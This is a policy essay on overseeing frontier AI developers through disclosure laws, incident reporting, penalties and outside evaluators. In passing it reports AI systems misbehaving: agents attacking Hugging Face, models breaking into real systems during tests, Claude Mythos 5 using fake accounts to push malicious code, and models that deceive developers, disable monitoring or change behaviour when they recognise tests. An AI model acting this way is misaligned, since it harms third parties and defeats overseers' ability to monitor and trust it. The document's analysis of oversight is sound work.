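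A law can regulate particular models or the company that builds them. A rule about the company does not need a new decision for every model update, and it can cover models that are never released. Ball gives these reasons for having private bodies oversee companies rather than individual models, and they also apply to a statute.

The state laws set thresholds for both models and companies. A company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, and it is a "large" one if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in revenue. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers its governance and security, but the framework only has to apply to its frontier models. A company could build a system from ten models that each took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the laws would not apply to any of them.

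The revenue test spares small companies heavy paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing has no revenue, so it would avoid that paperwork. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about any frontier model it released, such as the release date and intended uses. But the penalty clauses in all three states mention only large developers, so a smaller one could ignore those duties without being fined under these laws, although a more general law might apply. A drafter could avoid both problems by classing a developer as large if either its revenue or its research spending is high, and by attaching at least a modest penalty to every duty.

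Any threshold will also become outdated. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can write rules itself and consider adding reporting requirements. That makes New York's law easier to update, but also easier for a hostile administration to weaken.

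### Models that stay inside the company

The state laws require a developer to publish a report on a model once it deploys the model, which they define as making it available to a third party. A company that uses a powerful model only for its own research does not have to publish this report, so the public may not learn that the model exists.

The laws partly cover internal use. A framework must explain how the developer manages the risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule by giving written notice, while New York's office has to agree to the change. A developer that makes no assessment may have no summary to send, though it may then be breaking its own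 framework.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public, according to an official analysis for the California Assembly. Legislators changed that to confidential summaries. Secrecy is easier to defend here than for released models, since a description of an unfinished model's weaknesses could help a thief. But it also means scholars and journalists cannot press officials who receive a worrying summary and do nothing.

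The gap matters because a model can cause harm before anyone sells it. The agents that attacked another company in the summer of 2026 were running on experimental OpenAI models. Developers also use their strongest models to build the next ones, so a flaw could spread to later models before the developer had any duty to publish.

The AI Act's exemption for research before a model reaches the market leaves a similar gap, although signatories to the EU code agree to assess risks throughout development. A better trigger for disclosure would be the model's first extensive internal use or a test result above a set level, whichever came first. The developer could then have a week to send the regulator the test result, a description of the safeguards and the name of the person who approved continued use. The public could receive a short notice that a model had crossed the level, without the model's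 name or technical details.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

California, New York and Illinois all require a large developer to publish its framework and comply with it. These laws make voluntary promises enforceable, but they also reward vague ones. If a developer pledges to hold back any model scoring above 60% on a weapons test, it risks a penalty for releasing one that scores 61%. It would face almost no such risk if it had pledged only to "consider appropriate safeguards".

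New York tries to limit this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires only a description of how they "approach" it. The EU code goes further by requiring its signatories to define measurable levels of risk and assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A minimum list like this makes it harder for developers to weaken their promises but leaves them free to promise more.

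A developer can also change the promises in its framework. The state laws give it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so it could weaken a limit and release a model before telling the public. Requiring publication before a change takes effect would prevent this, with an exception for urgent changes that make the framework stricter.

A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators, no later than the day it releases each new frontier model. Illinois also asks for the summaries in a machine-readable format, so that outsiders can compare models without copying figures by hand. None of the three states requires publication before release, so outsiders usually learn about a danger when customers can already use the model.

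The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that California requires developers to report to the public, while the EU requires them to report to regulators. The EU code gives the AI Office the full report on a model's risks, but the public depends on the office to act on it. The state laws would be stronger if they also gave regulators the full assessments, since a summary may leave out an important result.

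Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests in all three states. Officials will instead publish yearly reports with anonymous, combined information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Anonymity will be difficult with only a few developers, because totals alone will be of little use to researchers and describing an incident in useful detail may identify the company.

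### What counts as an incident and how fast to report it

All three states recognise the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

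A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that broke into a hospital's computers and copied its records would not meet the first three definitions if nobody was hurt. It would meet the fourth only if it had also deceived its developer and increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it had. The attack by OpenAI's agents fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

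The Assembly's analysis shows that California's legislators narrowed some incident categories to events that cause harm. This spares officials many trivial reports, but it also hides near misses, which are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses. In American aviation, pilots and others report mistakes that hurt nobody to a separate, confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. An AI law could have a fast channel for serious harm and a slower one for cases in which a model escaped its limits without causing harm. Officials could then look for patterns across companies.

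The reporting deadline depends on both when the clock starts and how long it runs. Suppose an engineer finds on 1 March that a model has switched off part of its monitoring, and colleagues confirm on 20 March that it did so deceptively. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 March and had until 4 April to report it. In New York, the 1 March finding might already have given the company reason to believe that an incident had occurred, which would make the report due on 4 March. The different start dates account for 19 of the 31 days between the two deadlines.

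The EU code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It also requires follow-up reports until the company resolves the incident. In the American states, a developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. A short deadline means some first reports will be wrong, so it makes sense to pair New York's 72-hour deadline with compulsory follow-ups. All three states also require a warning to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

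### Who checks the redactions

A developer may redact parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information, and keep the original for five years.

The developer decides what to redact, and the state laws don't provide for routine review of that decision. In Illinois the auditor sees the unredacted originals, but the developer must send the state only a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and the provision on officials' requests for access also refers to the report "with redactions". Another provision protects any unredacted audit report the state holds from public requests, so the drafters must have expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could probably subpoena one,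 but that would take time and perhaps a court fight.

A clearer law would give the regulator the complete document from the start, as the EU code does, and let it order the company to restore any passage removed without good reason. The regulator would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a real secret. A company with a legitimate fear of leaks could show officials the most sensitive pages at its own offices.

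### Who enforces the law

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. SB 53 lets employees sue over its whistleblower protections, but none of the three laws lets an injured person or a campaign group seek the main penalties if the attorney general does not. This spares developers many weak claims, but it leaves enforcement to one elected official with many other duties.

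New York and Illinois also require large developers to register and to pay a share of the cost of running the law. These payments give the regulator a steadier source of money, which SB 53 does not provide. A developer may not build or run a frontier model in either state without registering, and operating without a current registration can cost it $1,000 a day. Registration differs from a licence because neither law lets officials refuse a company on the grounds that its model is dangerous.

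These laws penalize companies for failing to disclose, but they give no one the power to halt a model. New York's original version would have let the attorney general seek a court order as well as money, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The final text mentions only civil penalties. By contrast, the European Commission can remove a model from the EU market.

### Whether the penalties are large enough

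A company at SB 53's revenue threshold earns $500 million a year, or about $1.37 million a day, so the law's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue. A fine of 3% of annual revenue is about eleven days' revenue for a company of any size.

A company that is tempted to skip a required assessment would compare the penalty with the profit from releasing its model sooner. Breaking the law pays if

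G > (p × n × F) + R

where G is the gain from the early release, p is the chance that the state discovers the breach and wins its case, n is the number of violations, F is the penalty for each one, and R is the expected cost to the company's reputation.

Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10% and skipping the assessment would bring its release forward by a month. The table applies these assumptions to a company at the threshold and to one with revenue of $4.6 billion, Anthropic's figure for 2025.

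| | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $4.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in a day | $1.37 million | $12.6 million |
| Gain from releasing a month early | $4.2 million | $38.3 million |
| One SB 53 penalty | $1 million, or 17.5 hours' revenue | $1 million, or 1.9 hours' revenue |
| A fine of 3% | $15 million | $138 million |
| Expected SB 53 penalty at a 50% chance | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
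| Expected 3% fine at a 50% chance | $7.5 million | $69 million |

Leaving reputation aside, a single SB 53 penalty would not deter either company. The state would need to prove nine violations to make the early release not worthwhile for the smaller company, and 77 for the larger one. Under New York's and Illinois's higher penalty for repeat violations, those numbers fall to four and 27.

The 3% fine deters both companies once the chance of losing a case exceeds about 28%. This threshold doesn't depend on company size, because the gain and the fine both grow with it. For the smaller company, the EU's minimum cap of €15 million would apply instead, making the fine slightly larger. But a breach that leaves no public trace might have only a 10% chance of detection, so even the European fine would be too small. A regulator that cannot raise its fines can improve audits or get more reports from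 employees instead, since doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the penalty.

These figures treat extra revenue as profit and assume the maximum penalty. Even if costs took half the extra revenue, the single SB 53 penalty would still be too small. A court could also impose much less than the maximum, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

The higher penalties in the original bills came closer to deterring violations. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and New York's amendment cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. A $10 million penalty with a 50% chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $5 million, which is just enough to deter the smaller company in the example but far too little to deter the larger one.

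The way violations are counted can affect the total penalty more than the maximum for each one. California's general law against unfair competition allows at most $2,500 per violation, but in 2020 a court ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations. An appeals court later reduced the total to $302 million. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. A missing assessment could be one violation, one for each type of risk, or one for each day the model stays on sale. If each day counted, publishing a month late would cost up to $30 million. A drafter who wants violations counted daily should write that into the law rather than leave it to a judge.

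Reputation may matter more than any of these sums. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expected before Anthropic's listing, a 0.01% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $150 million, which is more than the 3% fine in the table. A developer found to have lied about safety could also lose customers, staff and government contracts. But R is large only if people hear about the breach and object to it, and investors who want faster releases might welcome the decision that caused it.

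A law can also make the company surrender its profits from the breach. That is not enough on its own, because a company that keeps the money whenever it escapes detection still comes out ahead on average. But at a 50% chance of detection, adding this remedy would reduce the fine needed to deter the smaller company from $8.3 million to about $4.2 million.

### Enforcement so far

The most specific allegation under SB 53 concerns documents that OpenAI did not publish. In May 2026 the company issued a Frontier Governance Framework, promising to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of the four dangers in the EU code. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no tiers in the documents for three releases between June and September: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6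 itself and GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and had given Astra the highest rating for cyberattacks. The Midas Project replies that the older framework does not assess loss of control, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, says that a company has to follow the rules it sets. OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was confident it had complied, and described the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices meet particular legal requirements. This answer is weak if OpenAI promised tiers in the newer framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

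If a court agreed, the maximum penalty would be $3 million if it counted one violation for each release, or $12 million if it also counted each of the four missing tiers separately. Even $12 million would be small for OpenAI, but a small nonprofit needed few resources to make the allegation. Anyone can check whether a document contains a tier, while a false test result would have been harder for the group to find.

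California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further by using older laws. In August he opened a formal investigation into the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September and said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

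In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Those laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

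The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes this and told Boone that it had engaged constructively with the office and published detailed technical and independent reports. The court has not decided who is right. If the allegation is accurate, a right to unredacted records and a daily fine for withholding them would have helped Bonta more than a larger penalty for the original breach.

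The EU's AI Office can demand such records, and the Commission can fine a company for withholding them, but these powers date only from 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. A developer that sent the AI Office blog posts instead of the records could be fined up to 3% of its turnover for the incomplete answer alone.

### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

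Congress can override state AI laws, which is called preemption. In May 2025 congressional leaders considered a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it from a budget bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a later proposal to put preemption into the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms and broadcasting, also opened an inquiry into whether it could override state AI rules.

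A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so in Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, President Trump threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. He also told the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge such laws in court. Dunne finds that the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow some of their legislation, but did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

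Developers reasonably complain about having to follow many different laws. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. For now the burden seems modest, because a company that met New York's reporting deadline and Illinois's audit rule would satisfy most of the other states' requirements. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

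In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would turn the three states' approach into federal law. If such a law set a maximum for state requirements, rather than a minimum that states could exceed, New York would lose its power to add requirements. If it also took enforcement away from state attorneys general, a president who controlled the federal agency could block enforcement, and no state could step in.

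The state laws already allow a federal standard to replace some of their requirements. California can let developers satisfy its incident rules by following an equivalent federal standard. New York can do the same, but developers must still send the state copies of their reports, so its officials would notice if federal enforcement stopped. Illinois accepts a federal standard as a substitute only if that standard also requires independent audits. New York's version is the best protection against a federal rule that goes unenforced, and sending the copies takes developers almost no extra effort.

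A less obvious loophole in SB 53 is that it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Federal officials could exempt a company from a disclosure duty by signing a contract that forbids the disclosure, without a vote in Congress and perhaps without public notice. Limiting the exception to classified work, and requiring developers to tell the state when they rely on it, would protect military secrets without letting other federal contracts override the law.

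## Verifying what a company says about itself

A disclosure law can make a developer publish a test result, but readers cannot tell from the document whether the result is accurate, so somebody has to check it. Some claims are much easier to check than others. A checker can usually confirm from records whether a company ran a test on 3 June. A tester can try a sample of requests to see whether a model refuses to help with weapons, but can never try every request. A claim that the risk of catastrophe is low concerns events that have not happened, so a checker can only judge whether the evidence supports it.

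### Four ways to check a claim

The most direct way to check a company's test result is to repeat the test on the same version of the model, under the conditions in which people use it. In September 2026, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI warned that developers often run models internally with safeguards switched off, and that published tests may not reflect this use (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). A checker who tests only the public version could confirm every published score and still miss the more dangerous configuration.

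Tests can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for test awareness, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. A score of 6 means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for not saying whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. An outsider who repeats such a test may get the same distorted result.

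Outside testers also tend to get less access than a company's own staff. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests adjusting hours of testing to reflect this:

weighted hours = hours × independence × access

Mehta's formula weights hours of testing by the tester's independence, which has a maximum of 1, and by their access. The access weight is 1 for someone who can examine the model's internals and 0.2 for someone who can only send it questions. A thousand hours by a fully independent tester with question-only access would count as 200, the same as a thousand hours by an in-house team with full access and an independence score of 0.2. Mehta's access weights are placeholders and the in-house score is invented, but the formula shows why a good checker needs both independence and access.

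Inspecting records can reveal events that no test would reproduce. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator, its staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely and found nothing else as serious. The prospect of an outside reader evidently improved the search. But Anthropic still relied on AI to review the flagged transcripts, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used on the agents' records in OpenAI's case "super, super unreliable". Human checkers should therefore read a random sample themselves, including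 transcripts that the software did not flag.

Interviews can uncover things nobody wrote down, such as a manager discouraging a warning. The checker should choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present. Staff opinions are weaker evidence about a model's abilities. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey when it argued in February 2026 that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The evaluator METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and broad answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

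Finally, a checker can review a company's written argument that risk is low. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, into eight main claims. Anthropic claims, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped its notice. The company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. Listing the claims separately lets a checker find the weakest one, but the checker must also look for dangers the list leaves out.

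### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or training had proved reliable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

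The two conclusions are compatible, as a simple model shows:

risk = m × s × c

Here m is the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, s is the chance that safeguards then fail, and c is the chance that the model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The figures in the table are invented, with s fixed at 50%.

| | Weak model (c = 1%) | Stronger model (c = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment unlikely (m = 10%) | 0.05% | 1.5% |
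| Misalignment fairly likely (m = 40%) | 0.2% | 6% |

If the company has badly underestimated misalignment, the risk from the weak model is still small, but the same mistake adds 4.5 percentage points to the risk from the stronger one. A reviewer can therefore accept the rating for July's models but reject the argument as a reason to trust later ones. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic had already raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

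Jurkovic and colleagues described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after its comments but did not alter their conclusions. The veto right was still a serious weakness in the arrangement, because the public would not normally learn of a review that a company had blocked.

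Two more documents followed on 5 November, after METR had gained much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers could not tell how close to two the estimate was.

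The new terms let Anthropic redact non-public information but allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In November METR saw far more than the October reviewers, who had seen little and published their review intact, but it had to ask readers to trust its interpretation.

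Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify cleanly. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, partly so that other scientists can identify evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly. Her argument for publishing is persuasive for methods and test results, but weaker for details that would help a rival train a more capable model. A regulator could inspect those details in confidence.

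### What government institutes test and publish

The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Mehta notes that it concentrates on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that it cannot penalise companies or require them to report incidents. It needs developers' consent to test unreleased American models, but not to test models whose parameters anyone can download. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its work with American companies is less visible, although OpenAI reported that month that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day.

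The UK's AI Security Institute examines AI models' cyber, biological and chemical dangers, whether they evade human control, and how easily users can defeat their safeguards. It publishes some findings about named models, including the jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5. In August 2026 it also reported an incident during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

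The institute's candour let outsiders learn from a failure that embarrassed both it and the company. The failure also showed that government testers can endanger bystanders and need supervision themselves. Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 had behaved more aggressively than the other models they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models did better because their training had improved or because they recognised the test. An official result can therefore leave open the most important question, why a model behaved as it did, even when both sides accept the measurements.

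### Evaluators, auditors and supervisors

People often use these words interchangeably, but the roles carry different powers.

| | Evaluator | Auditor | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | How does the model behave, and how dangerous is it? | Did the company meet a written standard? | Is the company operating safely, and what must it change? |
| Access | What the company agrees to give | What a contract or law requires | What the supervisor demands under a statute |
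| Payment | Donors, governments or the company | Usually the company | A levy or public funds |
| Power | Warn, and publish if the terms allow | Refuse to approve | Order changes, impose penalties, sometimes close the business |

METR belongs in the first column. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Companies and journalists can still give the impression of more oversight than that. The White House Accord allows either an auditor or an evaluator as its external layer, and PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) uses "auditors" for people whom the bill calls embedded evaluators. A true audit needs a standard, and until somebody writes one for frontier AI, an auditor can do little more than compare a company's conduct with its own safety framework.

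### Five questions about independence

A checker's independence depends on who pays it, who appoints it, who can dismiss it, who may publish its findings and who can order a stop. Two failures show why a checker needs to be independent in more than one of these ways.

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting and other work outside the audit. Andersen's partners therefore stood to lose more than an audit fee if they upset the client. Carl Bass, one of the firm's accounting specialists, objected to Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in 2001 after Enron complained. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. It also gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor and made lead partners rotate every five years, but the audited company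 still pays the auditor.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this role, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. During development, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful, and key FAA staff did not understand the change. That software later pushed down the noses of two aircraft before they crashed.

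The FAA had the authority to refuse a certificate, but its information came from people whom Boeing paid and managed. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in these roles perceived undue pressure. Boeing later admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Delegation is probably unavoidable in a field this technical, so the state needs enough of its own experts to notice when a delegate's account has changed, and serious penalties for lying to a checker.

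| Question | Andersen at Enron | Boeing's delegated staff | METR at Anthropic | US bank supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Enron | Boeing | Donors, with free model access from developers | Banks through compulsory fees, or the central bank |
| Who appoints? | Enron | Boeing, under FAA rules | Anthropic invites METR, which picks its staff | The state |
| Who can dismiss? | Enron | Boeing | Anthropic can end the access | The state |
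| Who may publish? | Andersen published its opinion but not its files | The FAA received the findings | METR, though Anthropic can redact | The supervisor publishes formal orders but keeps most findings secret |
| Who can order a stop? | Nobody, though Andersen could refuse to sign | The FAA | Anthropic | The supervisor |

### Embedded evaluators and California's AB 1

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators who would verify safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic began in October with six people from METR. According to the Japanese article *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access* (Akinai, 2026), they use company hardware and office space and have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis.

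This improves on the October review because the evaluators can look beyond a finished report and the company can no longer suppress their conclusions. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement still falls far short, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as the company allows. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Rules for financial auditors would probably prohibit several of these relationships. Gyges is right that METR cannot restrain an unwilling Anthropic, but the right to publish is important because it lets METR inform people who might.

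Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it. METR relies on donations, though developers also give it model access and computing credits. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture announced a business group built around Anthropic's models and said it planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use them. Accenture is much too large to depend on Anthropic for income, but the partnership gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, as consulting work gave Andersen a reason to stay on good terms with its clients.

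OpenAI has promised access, but all five questions remain open until it publishes its terms. Those terms should also protect ordinary conversations with evaluators, especially since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that was partly about contact with METR.

California legislators introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement Act, on 7 December, with the state's Department of Justice as a co-sponsor. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports the bill and describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The bill would lower the computing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. It also has sections on penalties, emergency shutdown and a state preparedness centre.

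If AB 1 becomes law, evaluators will no longer need a chief executive's goodwill to get access, but their independence will depend on the detailed rules. A developer that could choose its evaluator from an approved list, negotiate the fee and replace the evaluator each year would have much the same influence that Enron had over its auditor. It would not have that influence if a public body assigned evaluators and a levy funded their fees, especially if the state also had to approve any dismissal. Similarly, the section on emergency shutdown creates an outside check only if it lets an official order a shutdown, rather than just requiring developers to be capable of one.

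If evaluators had to report serious findings to the state as well as the company, they could also warn the state about a model in training without first negotiating redactions for a public report.

### Bank supervision as a model

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is useful mainly for showing that the evaluators lack statutory authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervision also began by agreement among banks and only later became binding by statute.

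Many bank supervisors charge the banks they oversee without letting each bank choose its supervisor. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges each national bank a fee based on its size, and the European Central Bank also charges supervisory fees. A bank that dislikes its examiner cannot withhold the money. Funding from general taxes would also separate the supervisor from the company, but a legislature could cut the budget after lobbying, so a levy fixed by formula is harder to use as a threat against the supervisor.

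Bank supervisors also have powers of increasing severity, so they can respond to a small failure without closing the bank. The table lists possible equivalents for frontier AI.

| Step | Bank supervision | Equivalent for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | A written finding with a deadline | Repair a gap in monitoring within 30 days |
| Order | A binding order to change a practice | Stop giving test agents internet access |
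| Penalise | A fine, or the removal of an executive | A fine for hiding test results from an evaluator |
| Restrict | A limit on growth or a line of business | A cap on computing power for new training runs |
| Stop | Withdrawal of the licence | A halt to training, release or internal use |

Restrictions are especially useful because the company can keep operating while it fixes the problem. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its existing size. The bank continued to serve customers but had a strong reason to satisfy the Federal Reserve, which kept the cap in place for more than seven years.

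The case of Credit Suisse shows that frequent inspections do not guarantee results. Between 2018 and 2022, the Swiss supervisor, Finma, carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank. It recorded 382 points that needed action and classed 113 of them as high or critical risk. The bank nevertheless had repeated scandals, and it lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when one client, the investment firm Archegos, collapsed. Customers withdrew deposits, and in March 2023 the authorities arranged an emergency takeover by its rival UBS.

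Finma, the Swiss financial regulator, had information and time, but there were gaps in the sanctions it could use. It could not fine a bank, and it later asked for that power and for rules making senior managers personally responsible. Its strongest sanction, withdrawing the licence, could have set off the crisis it wanted to prevent. Swiss banks also choose and pay the audit firms that do part of Finma's inspecting.

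A supervisor of frontier AI would face a similar difficulty if hospitals, banks and government departments relied on one developer's model. An order to switch it off might cause immediate harm, so officials would hesitate. They would find it easier to halt a training run or the release of a new model while existing services continued. The law should therefore give them those powers separately and require them to explain in writing when a critical finding stays unresolved past its deadline.

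Embedding can also make supervisors too sympathetic to the company they supervise. In 2009 the finance scholar David Beim reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its staff deferred too much to the banks. A supervisory agency could rotate its staff and pair those inside the company with colleagues outside it who review their conclusions.

### Cost, leaks and scarce expertise

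The direct cost of outside checking is small by the industry's standards. METR estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is roughly 0.1% of the spending commitments that fall due for Anthropic alone in the year after September 2026. Delay could cost a developer much more, since a month's wait for a major model may cost tens of millions of dollars. Evaluators who follow a model throughout training can do much of their work before the release date, which is a good argument for embedding them.

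Leaks are a more serious concern, because an evaluator that works with several developers holds secrets from all of them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for unreleased models.

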